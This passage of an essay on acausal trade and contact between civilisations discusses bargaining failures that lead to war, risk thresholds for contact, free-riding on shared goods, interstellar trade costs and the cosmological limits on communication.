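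The other main reason is that the sides can't commit to a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help, because the victim won't be there to retaliate. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first has a better than 70% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth more than $50, so at least one side will be tempted to attack, no matter how they divide the money.

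Shifts in power cause a similar problem. Suppose the sides divide $100 in each of three rounds, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. B has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance from the second round on. After subtracting the $20 cost of war, fighting now is worth 0.5 × $300 − $20 = $130 to B. Fighting in the second round would be worth 0.1 × $200 − $20 = $0, so A would no longer have to offer B anything. B therefore does better by attacking now, even if A offers it the whole $100 in the first round. Both would prefer $50 each in every round, but A can't commit to paying B once A is stronger.

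Fearon mentions a third possible explanation, that the sides can't divide what they are fighting over, but finds it less convincing because they could usually add payments or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that this is another commitment problem rather than a separate explanation.

Civilisations that could predict each other well enough to trade in isolation would have fewer secrets, so they should be less prone to wars of miscalculation. Prediction wouldn't solve the problem of shifting power, which can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant. That problem could be severe over long distances, because a civilisation might grow enormously while a message was in transit. The galaxies between A and B could also be hard to divide peacefully, since owning them would make either side stronger. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly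 because it expected him to use them to press for more.

### When contact is worth the risk

The example with square-root returns makes it possible to compare these benefits and dangers. A's best payoff in isolation was √(1 + q²), where q is the probability that B gives the same share as A and doesn't simply give nothing. Suppose contact raises q to 1, but brings a probability r of a conflict that leaves each side with 0.5. Contact is better for A if

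(1 − r) × √2 + 0.5r > √(1 + q²).

If q was 0.5, A got 1.118 in isolation, and contact is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.32. If q was already 1, contact adds nothing, and any risk of conflict makes it a loss.

| Probability q in isolation | Payoff in isolation | Highest acceptable risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 1.031 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 18% |
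| 0.9 | 1.345 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0% |

The situation is symmetrical, so the same limits apply to B and to the sum of their utilities. These limits would be lower if the conflict also harmed others.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how bad a conflict would be. With q at 0.5, it falls from 32% to 21% if a conflict leaves both sides with nothing. It falls to 2.6% if a conflict leaves each side with −10 because they do things to each other that are much worse than nothing.

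New plans can justify contact even between perfect cooperators. If A and B could share techniques that doubled what each unit of resources produced, each would get 2 instead of 1.414. Contact would then be worthwhile at any risk below about 39%, even with q at 1. A civilisation that already cooperates well in isolation has little use for the other's promises, so it should care mainly about what it could learn or receive from the other.

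The calculation treats q and r as separate, but they are probably related. If A and B reason so similarly that A's help is strong evidence that B will help, A's attack would also be strong evidence that B will attack. Agents who follow EDT would then have another reason not to attack. Contact may be both most useful and most dangerous for agents whose choices are unrelated, because they have more to gain from contracts and less reason not to attack.

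### Paying for shared goods

Contact creates different problems when millions of agents want the same thing. In the earlier million-person example, everyone gained a thousandfold by switching from private projects to a good that all of them valued slightly. Forethought examines whether people who can talk and sign contracts would switch.

It imagines a society with $100 trillion, in which each person's utility is

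√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what the person spends on basic needs, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
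| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone gets 0.025 units of utility from a dollar spent on simulations and almost nothing from a dollar spent on the shared good. With coordination, each dollar a person contributes to the shared good comes with a dollar from each other person, which makes it worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

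But each person would do better still by *free-riding*, which means keeping their own money while the others pay. Forethought initially hoped that voluntary contracts could prevent this. An assurance contract, for example, takes effect only if enough people sign it. If everyone has to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block the project. If 90% is enough, each person has reason to sign only if their signature has a good chance of being decisive.

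Forethought calculates how often such contracts would succeed. If 1,000 people each value the shared good 1% as much as their own and 90% of them must sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. If 100 million people each value the shared good 0.1% as much, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001%, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

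Other schemes have similar weaknesses. Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but people can still hope that others will pay instead. Matching people's donations requires money from somewhere else. Very capable agents might even change their own values to stop wanting the shared good, so that the organisers would leave them out of the contract. The organisers could respond by promising to include anyone who had ever wanted it, but then each side would try to commit before the other. Forethought hasn't ruled out a solution, and has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid.

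For now, causal contact favours taxation. A government can make everybody contribute, so nobody can free-ride, but it also makes people pay for goods they don't value. One commenter on Paul Christiano's post *Moral public goods* similarly calls coercion "an active ingredient" when a state feeds the hungry. Another doubts that charity shows much concern for the shared good, arguing that donors who mainly wanted a world without extreme poverty would try harder to organise collective efforts. People who give in order to feel or look generous might gain little from either taxes or acausal cooperation.

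ECL avoids free-riding in a different way. If an agent keeps its money, that is evidence that correlated agents keep theirs, so it can't expect to benefit from their contributions without contributing itself. Forethought adds that ECL doesn't depend on how power is distributed on Earth. A single ruler has nobody on Earth to coordinate with and buys none of the shared good in the table, but could still coordinate with agents elsewhere in the universe.

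This works only to the extent that the agents' choices are correlated. In the example, giving a dollar to the shared good is worthwhile if the number of other agents, multiplied by their average correlation with the giver, exceeds five billion. (This ignores any agents who share the giver's private goals.) The average correlation would have to be above one half with 10 billion agents, but could be less than one part in ten billion with 10²⁰ agents. A government doesn't need this correlation, since it can tax people who reason in completely different ways, but it does need causal contact with them.

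### Delays and horizons

Taxation and trade are both slow over astronomical distances. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a deliberately playful paper written in 1978, Krugman (2010) works out how such distances would affect prices. He expects round trips to take several hundred years. A merchant who buys a cargo gives up the interest the money would have earned at home, so a voyage is profitable only if prices on the two planets differ enough to cover the lost interest.

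If N is the travel time in each direction and r is the annual interest rate, competition between merchants leaves relative prices on the two planets apart by a factor of

(1 + r)²ᴺ.

With a journey of 100 years each way and interest at 2%, this factor is about 52, even if the ships are free. Krugman proves that merchants should calculate interest by the planets' clocks, even though time passes more slowly on a fast ship, because a bond left at home keeps growing at the usual rate. He also proves that competition would equalise interest rates on the two planets.

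Acausal trade avoids these charges because no goods are in transit. Krugman also assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly over indefinite periods. Civilisations that could forecast each other's prices this well would already have much of the knowledge they needed to trade without contact.

Between galaxies, the expansion of space also limits how many messages two places can ever exchange. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates this limit for a civilisation that spreads outwards from a home galaxy. Travel and communication both use up the distance to the event horizon, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years. If ships move at a fraction v of the speed of light, and a colony at distance R then exchanges n messages with home, one after another,

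R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years.

The share of the civilisation's final volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is 1/(1 + vn)³.

| Speed of expansion | At least one message home | A message and a reply | Ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% | 2% |
| Close to 100% | 12.5% | 4% | 0.08% |

If a civilisation expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of it will never be able to send a message to its home galaxy. Near the speed of light, this is true of seven eighths of it. A fast-growing civilisation would therefore become isolated from most of its own colonies, as well as from aliens it has never met.

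Even nearby places have a limited number of messages. Olson estimates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 with NGC 300, a galaxy six million light years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. The long conversations that help players with private information would have to fit within those numbers. (Galaxies that gravity binds together, such as those in our Local Group, don't face this limit.)

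How far an agent should expand also depends on whether its values are local. Olson considers an example from Bostrom in which a superintelligence cares only about a small region around its home planet, but gathers distant resources to protect that region and plan for it. Such an agent should stop expanding at the point where colonies can no longer signal home, because colonies beyond it can't help the home region. An agent that values what happens in the colonies has reason to continue.

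Neighbouring civilisations can also limit each other's expansion without fighting. Olson's earlier *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) models two expanding civilisations that want neither to share resources nor to fight over them. They stop where they meet, so each ends up with less space than it would have had alone. If high speeds are practical, an observer who sees two such civilisations is likely to run into one of them whichever way it expands. Civilisations beyond each other's horizons never have to divide up space.

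Agents cannot contact partners in some of the regions that matter for acausal trade, so in those cases it doesn't matter whether contact would be worth its risks. According to *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016), we cannot learn anything about other bubble universes by observation unless one has collided with ours.

Civilisations that can still make contact don't have to hurry. Ord calculates that the volume we can affect shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, so waiting a million years to set out would make about 0.02% of the galaxies we can now reach unreachable. A civilisation could spend that time working out whether contact was safe, although a particular partner near the limit might become unreachable in the meantime.

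Civilisations won't always be able to choose whether to stay in contact. Ord divides the future into an era of connection and an era of isolation, which begins in about 150 billion years, when separate groups of galaxies can no longer affect one another. A war or a dangerous ideology could spread from one place to many others during the era of connection, but once the groups are isolated, a disaster in one can't reach the rest. Ord thinks a civilisation would want to set its outposts on a good course before losing touch with them.

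This order of events might combine some advantages of contact and isolation. While still connected, civilisations could share knowledge, learn what the others valued and agree on what each would do later. Even a causal decision theorist could have reason to make a binding commitment at that stage, just as she does before being duplicated. Once isolated, the civilisations could no longer attack one another. But the agreement would have to last through trillions of years of changing values, and nobody could check whether the others were keeping it.
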